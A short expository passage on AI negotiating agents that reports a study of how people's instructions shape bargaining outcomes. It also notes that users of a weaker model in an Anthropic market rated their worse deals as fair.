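How people instruct an agent can also matter. In *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025), Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues invited people to write instructions for bargaining agents and ran more than 180,000 negotiations between the agents. Warm agents did better on all the main measures, and dominant ones were good at claiming a larger share of the gains. Two firms that rent the same model could therefore get different results, but a rival that learns a firm's instructions can easily copy them.

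In Anthropic's market, the people with the weaker model did not realise they were doing worse, and according to AI Analyse they rated their deals as fair. A purchasing manager in that position would have no reason to replace an agent that seemed to work, so the loss could continue until someone compared its prices with those a better agent could get. But a firm that made the comparison could remove the disadvantage by renting the stronger model, Opus 4.5, which was available to anyone.
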